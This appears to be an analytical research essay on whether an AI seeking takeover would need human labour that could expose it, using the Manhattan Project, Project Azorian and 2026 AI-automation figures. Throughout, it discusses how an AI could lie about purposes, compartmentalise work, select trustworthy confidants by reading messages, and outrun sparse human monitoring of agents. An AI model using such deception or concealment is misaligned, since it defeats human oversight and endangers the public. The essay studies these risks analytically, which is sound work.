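The same tactic failed eight years later. In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked the company to refuse classified military work. In their letter, quoted in Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026), they warned that harmful uses could otherwise occur without their knowing or being able to stop them. Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes fighting the deal from inside the company and then leaving.

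Sofia Liguori joined Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, in 2023 and first worked on AI to route electricity through the grid more efficiently. In October 2026, six months after the Pentagon agreement, she resigned over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

The people who build Google's models can understand the technical objective thoroughly without knowing the ultimate use, because a general-purpose model can help with almost anything and the military runs it on networks the builders cannot see. This is a serious problem for the fourth premise. The more things a product can do, the less its makers can learn from its design about its eventual use.

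### When workers guess

People also guess what they haven't been told. Doodson guessed from tidal numbers that the location was Normandy, and Szilard thought important matters leaked through compartments anyway. Sometimes a security measure is the clue. Szilard recalled that when telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos suddenly stopped, he realised a bomb test must be close.

Canby and Kemp also noticed odd details but did not work out what they meant. One reason is that a clue helps only if it is much more likely under the true explanation than under the false one. Suppose Kemp had put the odds against a secret salvage at 10,000 to 1, then found four unrelated details, each ten times as likely on a salvage ship as on a mining ship. Each detail should divide the odds by ten, so four would make a salvage about as likely as not. But if the owner is an eccentric who might order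 almost anything, each detail may be only twice as likely on a salvage ship. Four of them would then divide the odds by sixteen, leaving 625 to 1 against.

The numbers are invented, but they show why Hughes was a good choice. An oddity that might have exposed an ordinary mining company looked like one more of his whims. Kemp also had to think of a salvage before he could estimate its probability. According to Marine Technology News' *A Project Called Azorian* (2025), the Soviet sailors who watched the ship at work concluded that the Americans were looking for oil, even though their own navy was missing a submarine.

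Doodson had a much easier puzzle, because tides were his field and he knew that the Admiralty was being secretive about a coast during a war. This suggests that expertise helps most when the worker already has a short list of possible purposes. On a project with no precedent, even an expert may not know what a normal specification looks like. Novelty is part of what makes work creative, so creative workers may sometimes be easier to deceive than the machinist, who has seen many brackets.

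Creative workers, however, ask more questions. The drone's designer might suggest landing at the hospital, which would be simpler than lowering a box on a cable. A real hospital would probably agree. The smuggler has to either accept a drone that is wrong for the job or invent a reason to refuse, and that reason has to stay consistent with the answers to later questions. A false purpose fails when the invented reasons become less believable than the truth.

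A capable AI could probably invent a hospital in convincing detail, including trees that make landing impossible. But its lies would have to lead the designer to the drone it actually wanted, so it would need to understand the design problem quite well itself. Where it didn't, and the designer asked a question it had not foreseen, an honest answer might be the only useful one.

### Those who stayed and those who objected

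The fifth premise is that people who learn the purpose will refuse, warn others or obstruct. Most of the scientists at Los Alamos knew they were making an atomic bomb and stayed. However, they did not all know, or agree on, what it was for.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in January 1944 because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that Groves remarked over dinner that March that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Rotblat was shocked. He attended the council where the heads of the laboratory's sections met, so he knew about as much as anyone about the technical work, but he had learned nothing from it about this purpose. Someone who knew the project was building a bomb could still be wrong about whom it was meant for.

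Sherwin records in *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* that Rotblat decided to leave the project only in October 1944, when James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him that according to intelligence reports the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve and was the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience.

Rotblat's departure warned nobody, because he had to hide his reason for leaving. Security officers had a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He could show from the dates that the conversations in it were made up, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. He and Chadwick agreed to tell his colleagues that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

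Rotblat later asked others why they had stayed. The most common answer was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He believed that the majority had no moral qualms and were content to let other people decide how to use their work. He was writing forty years later, as the one who had left, and may have judged the rest a little harshly. He told Sherwin that he had felt a special responsibility because he believed he had started the British work on the bomb. Leaving must also have been easier because he answered to Chadwick, not Oppenheimer, and had a country to go back to.

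Szilard understood the project's purpose before it began. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* says that in January 1944 he urged Vannevar Bush to speed up the bomb, arguing that the public would not make the sacrifices peace required unless someone used atomic weapons in the war. By July 1945 Germany had surrendered, and he was circulating a petition to President Truman against using them on Japan. He had changed his mind as circumstances changed, without anyone disclosing a new purpose to him.

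On 4 July 1945, Szilard sent the petition to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In his cover letter, he reminded them that people condemned ordinary Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). Groves wrote to a British official the same day, asking for help collecting facts about Szilard (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*).

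Seventy people at the Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, signed the version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States*. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, many people at Oak Ridge also signed before the military authorities stopped the petition there, on the grounds that it implied the project had a usable weapon. The physicist Edward Teller was supposed to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists should not apply political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of giving in. Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*, counts more than 150 signatures in all and says that Groves delayed the petition until the bombs were ready, so Truman may never have seen it.

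The lack of signatures at Los Alamos is weak evidence of opinion there, because one conversation kept the petition from circulating. But the signers elsewhere were objecting to a use of the bomb. They were not withholding their labour, and by 17 July, the day after the successful test, they had little work left to withhold.

### Belief, alternatives and distance

Belief in the cause kept many people at work, and losing that belief seems to have mattered more than learning new information. Rotblat had one reason for making a bomb and left when it no longer applied. Colleagues who had a second reason, such as the war with Japan, could continue working without the first.

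To refuse, people also need a credible alternative, both to the job and to what the job is meant to achieve. Liguori could resign from DeepMind more easily than someone in Venezuela could give up tasks that pay a dollar an hour. It is also easier to stop building a weapon once you no longer fear the enemy will get it first. In 2025, when Google removed its pledge not to build weapons, DeepMind's chief executive cited global competition in AI as a reason, which is an argument that abstaining would achieve nothing.

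The crowd workers knew too little about how their labels would be used to have anything specific to object to. But the people closest to the product were often not the ones who protested either. Most of the Google petitioners worked on other things, and the 1945 petition came from Chicago, where Groves had kept Szilard out of the mainstream of the project and he had time to think. The objectors tended to know what was going on, but the work usually did not depend on them, so they had little of the leverage that comes from being hard to replace.

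### If the employer is an AI

An AI seeking control would have more trouble than Groves did with people who learned the truth, because few of them would share its goal. Groves also had the government and the law behind him, so Rotblat could not lawfully explain himself even to his friends. Someone who discovered a takeover plot could go to the police or the press, and most governments would want to know.

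But the AI might not have to hide everything. It could tell people they were working on a secret weapon and lie only about who would control it. Many would accept this, especially if they thought a hostile country was building the same thing. Their willingness to keep military secrets would also protect the AI.

A warning also has to convince someone. In late 1970 the Soviet naval attaché in Washington received an anonymous letter saying that the CIA was trying to recover a submarine that had sunk in the Pacific in March 1968. The Soviets did little, apparently because they thought raising a submarine from such a depth was impossible. A worker who reports that an AI is planning to seize power may get the same response from people who think AI can't do it.

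People may also learn a project's purpose too late to stop it. Kemp felt duped when he read about the submarine in 1975, but the ship had already completed its mission. People can also obstruct a plan they know nothing about. A strike by a marine engineers' union disrupted the ship's fitting out in November 1973, and a longer delay would have set the project back a year. But an AI's opponents could hardly count on a strike at the right moment.

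Groves could do without Rotblat, whereas a single credible warning might be enough to stop an AI. Suppose each person who learns the purpose has a 2% chance of raising the alarm convincingly, and they decide independently. With ten such people, the chance of at least one warning is 18%, and with a hundred it is 87%. So the fifth premise could be false of nearly everyone and still offer protection, provided the AI had to reveal the purpose to enough people.

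But they would probably not decide independently. People who work together share loyalties and talk each other out of things, as Oppenheimer did with Teller. An employer can also choose whom to tell. The CIA questioned Hollett's friends and neighbours about his drinking, his marriage and his temperament before clearing him, and it kept Kemp ignorant, probably because of his politics. An AI with access to people's messages could choose more carefully.

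## Takeover-relevant work that resists division

An AI would run less risk by confiding in nobody than by confiding in even carefully chosen people. Whether it could avoid confiding in anyone depends on the first two premises of the takeover argument, which are that it needs human labour it cannot replace and that some of this labour is creative or integrative. A takeover would surely involve creative and integrative work, but the second premise holds only if people have to do some of it. If the AI did the planning and designing itself and needed people only to carry boxes and replace cables, it would depend on them without having to confide in them.

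### When the integrator is an AI

At Los Alamos, the Governing Board had to see every division's findings, because only people could combine them. The CIA likewise had to give security clearances to the engineers who decided how to raise the submarine. Each person added to do this kind of work increased the risk of a leak.

An AI could do all of these jobs itself. It could read every group's results, decide what the next pieces should be, write the specifications and change the plan when something failed. Szilard's complaint that two related facts sat in different compartments would mostly no longer apply, because the AI would see what was in every compartment. A security officer wouldn't have to guess which groups needed to hear about Taylor's unstable surfaces, because the AI could apply the principle to each group's problem and send out only a revised drawing.

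The AI would then need people mainly for their physical work, their access, their authority and whatever skill nobody has written down. Suppose it manages the replacement of a hospital's heating system. It can choose the boilers, schedule the work ward by ward and check the invoices. It still needs a plumber to fit the pipes, a caretaker with the keys to the basement, and a manager to sign the contract and agree to close a ward. It also needs someone who knows that the old boiler cuts out on frosty mornings unless you open a certain valve first, which no manual mentions.

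Cotra makes a similar distinction when she asks how many people an AI population would need, and how much specialised expertise those people would need themselves. She points out that if the AI has all the knowledge, it can just direct them.

This creates a difficulty for the takeover argument. An AI has to understand a project to divide it well, and an AI that understands it that well can probably do most of the creative work itself. An AI that lacks the judgment to do so will need creative people, but it will also be bad at deciding what it can safely keep from each of them. So the protection the argument describes seems strongest against an AI of middling ability, which may not be able to take over anyway.

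That conclusion is a little too simple, because AI abilities are uneven. A system might do physics better than most professors but badly misjudge how a site foreman will react to a strange instruction. It could then need human judgment for one part of a project while expertly dividing the rest. Judging a design is also often easier than producing one. An AI that could not design a good building might still recognise one, so it could give several architects the same false brief and choose among their complete designs. Each architect would see the whole building and do integrative work, as Kemp did on the CIA's ship.

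### What workers leave out of their reports

An integrator who divides work into purpose-blind pieces gets poor feedback, because people don't report things they have no reason to think important. Nobody at Oak Ridge would have reported the container of uranium solution that alarmed Segrè, since nobody there knew that water made the uranium more dangerous. People at Los Alamos could have asked about it, but only if someone had already thought of the problem.

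Imagine that an AI runs a tomato greenhouse with one hired hand, who reads six thermometers each morning and reports the temperatures correctly. He has also seen leaves curling near the north door, but he doesn't report this because he was asked only for temperatures. Telling him to report anything unusual will help only if he knows what tomato plants usually look like.

Suppose he could notice 200 small oddities in a week, two of which matter. If he understands plants, he might report ten and include both. If he picks ten at random, he will include an important one about once every ten weeks. No human manager would want to read all 200, but an AI could do so in seconds. Writing them down, however, would take him nearly seven hours at two minutes each. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate how the time needed to write reports would limit what he could tell an AI, even one that could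 read everything.

A camera on his head would solve more of this problem. In the society that Cotra and Lee discuss, workers wear cameras and earpieces, so the AI would see the leaves whether or not the worker thought them interesting. The objection about feedback is therefore weaker against an AI with good cameras than it would have been against Groves, who had to rely on written reports and visits. The objection still partly holds, because a camera does not capture a smell or the stiffness of a valve, and it shows only what the worker happens to look at.

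An AI could also learn by trial and error, as Cotra expects. This is plausible for work where mistakes do little harm and show up quickly. Trial and error would help less if the AI had something to hide, because some mistakes would ruin months of work and others would make people ask questions. The circuit-board engineers von Hippel describes had nothing to hide, and they still had to move some diagnoses between the laboratory and the factory seven times.

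The simplest remedy is to teach the greenhouse worker about tomatoes. He will then report the leaves, even if he is wrong about who owns the greenhouse or where the crop is going. Poor feedback is therefore a good reason to give workers technical context, but seldom a reason to tell them the purpose. It is unclear how much an AI would lose by withholding context from people. In the closest available measurement, Yuan and colleagues' agents did somewhat worse when they could not look up one another's results, but those agents were AI models rather than people.

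### Seven kinds of work

How much an AI would have to explain depends on the kind of work. The entries in this table are rough judgments about ordinary examples of each kind.

| Kind of work | Can someone specify the pieces in advance? | How tightly do the pieces constrain one another? | Who can recognise success? | What must a human contributor know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture to specification | Yes, once there is a design | Loosely, within tolerances | An inspector with gauges | The drawing and the trade |
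| Construction | Mostly | Moderately | Inspectors, then users | The plans and the site |
| Laboratory experiment | The procedure, but seldom the next experiment | Tightly, from one result to the next question | Someone who understands the hypothesis | The technique, and what would be surprising |
| Fault-finding in a running plant | No | Tightly | Anyone, once the plant runs properly | The plant and its history |
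| AI research | Partly | Tightly in some parts | Automatic tests, for some goals | The technical objective |
| Strategy | No | Very tightly | Often nobody until late | Nearly everything, including the purpose |
| Persuasion and command | The words, but not the response | Moderately, since messages must agree | Whoever sees what people do next | A reason they will accept |

Manufacturing is the easiest work for an employer to divide while keeping its purpose secret, for the same reasons that applied to the machinist's bracket. A harmful project can also be split into many requests that each look harmless.

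Construction is a little harder to divide because sites contain surprises. If a crew digging foundations finds an old drain, someone has to decide whether to move the drain or the building. That person needs to know what the building has to support and what else is nearby. They will usually also know what kind of building it is, since it is hard to hide from an electrician that a hall full of computers is a data centre. But they can know this without knowing what the computers will run.

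A technician can follow a written procedure to test how well a glue holds in damp air. But when the samples fail in an unexpected place, someone has to decide whether this is a mistake or a discovery, and what to test next. Dividing the experiments among people who don't know the hypothesis would waste a lot of information. A chemist who knows the hypothesis will do much better, but can infer almost nothing from it about what the glue is for.

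Fault-finding is perhaps the best example of integrative work that an AI may need people to do. Lee's engineers in Taiwan know which settings prevent which problems on particular machines, and nobody can write a specification for finding a fault that hasn't been identified. Yet this work may reveal nothing about the AI's purpose, because the factory's owners and customers also want the factory to keep running. The engineers can know all the technical details and their employer's true purpose without learning why the AI wants chips.

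This weakens the fourth premise wherever an AI needs something people already want for themselves. The AI does not have to give power station workers a cover story, for example, because they have a good reason to keep the power on.

Strategy is at the opposite extreme. Planning a takeover requires weighing everything together, and a person could hardly help with the whole plan without learning its purpose. But an AI can do this work without physical labor or privileged access, and the more capable it becomes, the less reason it has to ask a person for help. It might still ask for advice on narrower questions, such as how a government usually responds to a power cut, and many people would answer those for ordinary reasons.

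Persuasion and command are different because they depend on how other people respond. An AI can write a speech without human help, and the audience need not know who wrote it. Using other people's authority is harder, because a bank has to ask where money came from and an official who grants a permit has to record what it is for. The employer may satisfy them with a false answer, but somebody can check it later. A soldier ordered to detain elected politicians also learns a good deal from the order, whatever explanation comes with it. For this kind of work, the takeover argument does not depend on whether creativity needs context, since the people involved learn what they are doing from the instruction itself.

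### Who does the thinking in late 2026

Some intellectual work comes to an AI without its surrounding context. *TheoPhysEval* (2026), for example, tests how well AI agents solve theoretical physics problems on their own.

Whoever sets a problem like this must decide what to ask and what would count as an answer, which is a large part of research. But an AI that could solve the problem itself would have no reason to hire a physicist.

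Agents are already cheap enough to try whole projects. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) evaluates them on physics research from start to finish. At its maximum effort setting, GPT-6 Astra averaged 1.7 hours and $27 per attempt, though the most expensive 5% of attempts cost more than $90. These figures don't measure the quality of the research, but at these prices an AI could try ten approaches to a problem for less than it would pay one person for a day's work.

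AI research itself matters more here, because an AI that could improve AI systems without people would need fewer people for everything else. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much of this work AI performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means that Claude can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below, where Claude does large portions of a task under close direction.

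None of the measured work reached the highest level, at which an AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. Anthropic based the estimate on its own models' ratings of internal records such as Slack messages, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the direction.

In most of this work, a person still chooses the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found the same pattern in about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool between October 2025 and April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. In the takeover argument, these roles are nearly reversed, with the AI holding the plan and people carrying out the pieces.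 But the finding reflects how people chose to use the tool, and they might have kept the planning even if Claude could have done it well.

Another internal Anthropic test measured planning more directly, by comparing Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Matching a researcher's judgment is not the same as improving on it, and a good next step is much smaller than a research programme. Still, the trend suggests that choosing the next piece of work, which an integrator does all day, will not always require a human.

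In an outside assessment, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was likely responsible for most of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). METR found that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people rather than working alone, but it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

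Those contributions are the best current candidates for integrative thinking that an AI would still need from people, but it is hard to say what they are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other companies go faster.

Even the people who supervise this research may soon lose the overall picture. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked every action. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and people looked at about 50 of the most serious. Groves worked hard to keep his workers from seeing the whole, but people in a laboratory like this could lose sight of it just because there was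 too much to read.

### Robots and hired hands

Physical work is being automated more slowly. Researchers on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that how well language models control robots depends heavily on how the two are connected. The models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but they could complete real navigation and object-handling tasks when they only supervised a pretrained program that controlled the movements.

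Here too the AI does well as an integrator, and the remaining weakness is in the parts it coordinates. *Robot-Use Agents*, a post by a researcher at MIT, adds that language models are slow between commands and may be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most where mistakes are dangerous. Its author suspects both problems can be overcome.

Some skills that looked hard to copy have turned out to be easy. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews the designer of a set of manual tests that robots passed within months. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but robots did both using only cameras. To train a robot, a person operates it by remote control hundreds of times, and a model learns from the recordings.

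Polanyi's cyclist cannot explain how to balance, but a machine that learns from demonstrations does not need an explanation of such unwritten skills. The people who give the demonstrations can also be purpose-blind and context-free, since someone can spread peanut butter in front of a camera without knowing what the robot will do later. Recordings are less useful for faults that occur once in five years, because there may be no examples to record.

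Lee expects people to remain necessary for a long time because the last bits of physical work are so scattered. He thinks it will often be cheaper to have a specialised machine do 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. Someone still has to be at a particular mine in Chile, or crawl under a floor to connect a cable. Cotra thinks thousands of people might be enough to support millions of robots, but Lee thinks it would take far more.

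If Lee is right, the first premise will hold for decades, but his examples give little support to the second. The person under the floor needs to know only which cable to connect. Scattered workers also have few chances to share what they know, so a large number of them might together know less than ten colleagues in one office.

A few AI agents already hire people for this kind of work. When RentAHuman opened in February 2026, one agent offered $100 to anyone who would hold a sign saying an AI had paid them to hold it, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. Others asked people to collect a parcel from a post office or photograph things an AI might find confusing. The Decoder thought the site was probably a gimmick.

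By December, RentAHuman was advertising more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire. But when YeckehZaare searched the site and a smaller competitor on 31 May, he found only 779 advertisements for actual tasks. Accounts labelled as agents or bots posted 72 of these, under 20 names, and people may have been running some of those accounts. So agents do hire people, but there is little sign yet that they do so on a large scale.

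The advertisements also show how an employer checks work it cannot see. Of the 779, 58% asked for written confirmation, 37% for a photograph and 27% for a video. Such proof covers only what the employer thought to ask about. For example, a photograph of a parcel on a doorstep confirms the delivery, but the courier may not mention that the house looked empty.

RentAHuman also sells human judgment by having people choose between versions of a design. Someone can pick the better of two posters using taste they couldn't explain, without knowing anything about the campaign. This works because each poster is already complete. Such comparisons would help an AI decide where to put the staircase in a house only if the AI could first produce several complete house designs worth comparing.

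By late 2026, AI does much of the programming in the leading laboratories and increasingly chooses the next step in research. Robots are starting to take over skilled handling, while scattered repairs, knowledge of particular industrial plants and legal authority still belong mostly to people. This order weakens the takeover argument, because the thinking work, which includes most of what is hard to do without the overall picture, is being automated first, and people can do much of the remaining work without learning much about its purpose.

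### What writers on takeover assume about human help

Writers who think an AI takeover is possible rarely describe one that depends on many people doing creative work for the AI. Some argue that a takeover wouldn't depend on this, while others mainly tell a story in which the help is easy to get.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) counts people whom an AI could hire, persuade or manipulate among the resources it might use, but does not assume that it would always succeed. Carlsmith estimates that if misaligned systems had already caused over a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, there would be a 40% chance of them going on to disempower nearly all of humanity. The remaining 60% could include cases where people notice and respond, and dependence-based leverage would matter in those cases. The estimate is Carlsmith's own judgment, and he does not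 derive it from how much labour an AI would need.

Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AI systems no more capable than people could outnumber them, because the computers used to train the first such system could then run hundreds of millions of copies. These copies would meet a takeover's need for thinking better than its need for physical work. For the physical work, Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could recruit human allies through deception, threats, or sincere promises to treat them well afterwards. A sincere promise is a problem for the fifth premise, since it gives people who learn the purpose a reason to help. But a promise from an AI that will soon not need them is not very reassuring, and someone would have to make the offer to people who might report it.

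Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that a superintelligence would find some way to win, though nobody can predict which. They compare this to chess against a far stronger player, where you can predict that you will lose but not the moves. In a story they tell, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it, gets people to work for it, and needs human industry until it can replace that industry. The story illustrates how human help might be available to an AI, but it is not evidence that the help would be available, and they do not offer it as a prediction.

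The general argument has a different weakness, which is that no fact about how work divides could count against it if a superintelligence can always find another way. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists among its references a critique by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The chess comparison is persuasive for a system that is far ahead of people at everything relevant. It is less persuasive for an earlier system that is brilliant at research but still depends on people to repair electrical transformers.

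*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a detailed scenario about that earlier period. In it, researchers at a leading American company find evidence that their best AI is misaligned, and someone leaks it to the press. A small committee must then decide whether to keep using the AI, with China close behind. In one ending, the committee votes to continue. People build factories and robots under the AI's guidance, knowing what they are building, and the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, when it no longer needs them. In the other ending, the committee slows down, and people eventually get a safer system.

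The takeover succeeds in the first ending even though there is a disclosure, a warning and a great deal of human labour. The AI does not need a secret project, because the government also wants the factories, so the AI hides only what it intends to do once they exist. The scenario does not show how likely such a vote would be, but it describes a route that the takeover argument overlooks, in which people know all the technical details and have their own purpose for the work, and the evidence about the AI's purpose is too uncertain to make them stop.

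*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) gives the clearest argument about authority. It is mainly about a small group using AI to seize a country. In the past, such a group needed the cooperation of many others, especially soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems can do their jobs, that check disappears. The paper also discusses the risk of AI systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve everyone until they were needed.

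The same reasoning applies to an AI acting for itself, and it concerns the work for which the takeover argument is strongest. A soldier ordered to detain politicians can see the order's purpose and might refuse, but a machine with a hidden loyalty would carry it out. How much protection remains depends on what governments automate. A state that kept people in its chains of command would keep some of that protection, even if machines became better at every other part of a soldier's job. As another safeguard, Davidson and colleagues propose building AI systems that refuse to help with coups.

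Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment involves no plot and requires only the first premise to fail. Governments and companies have had to take some account of people because they relied on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, that pressure weakens, even if every AI system does what its owner asks. People could understand what was happening and still lose their influence, because a threat to stop working has little effect on an employer who has already replaced them.
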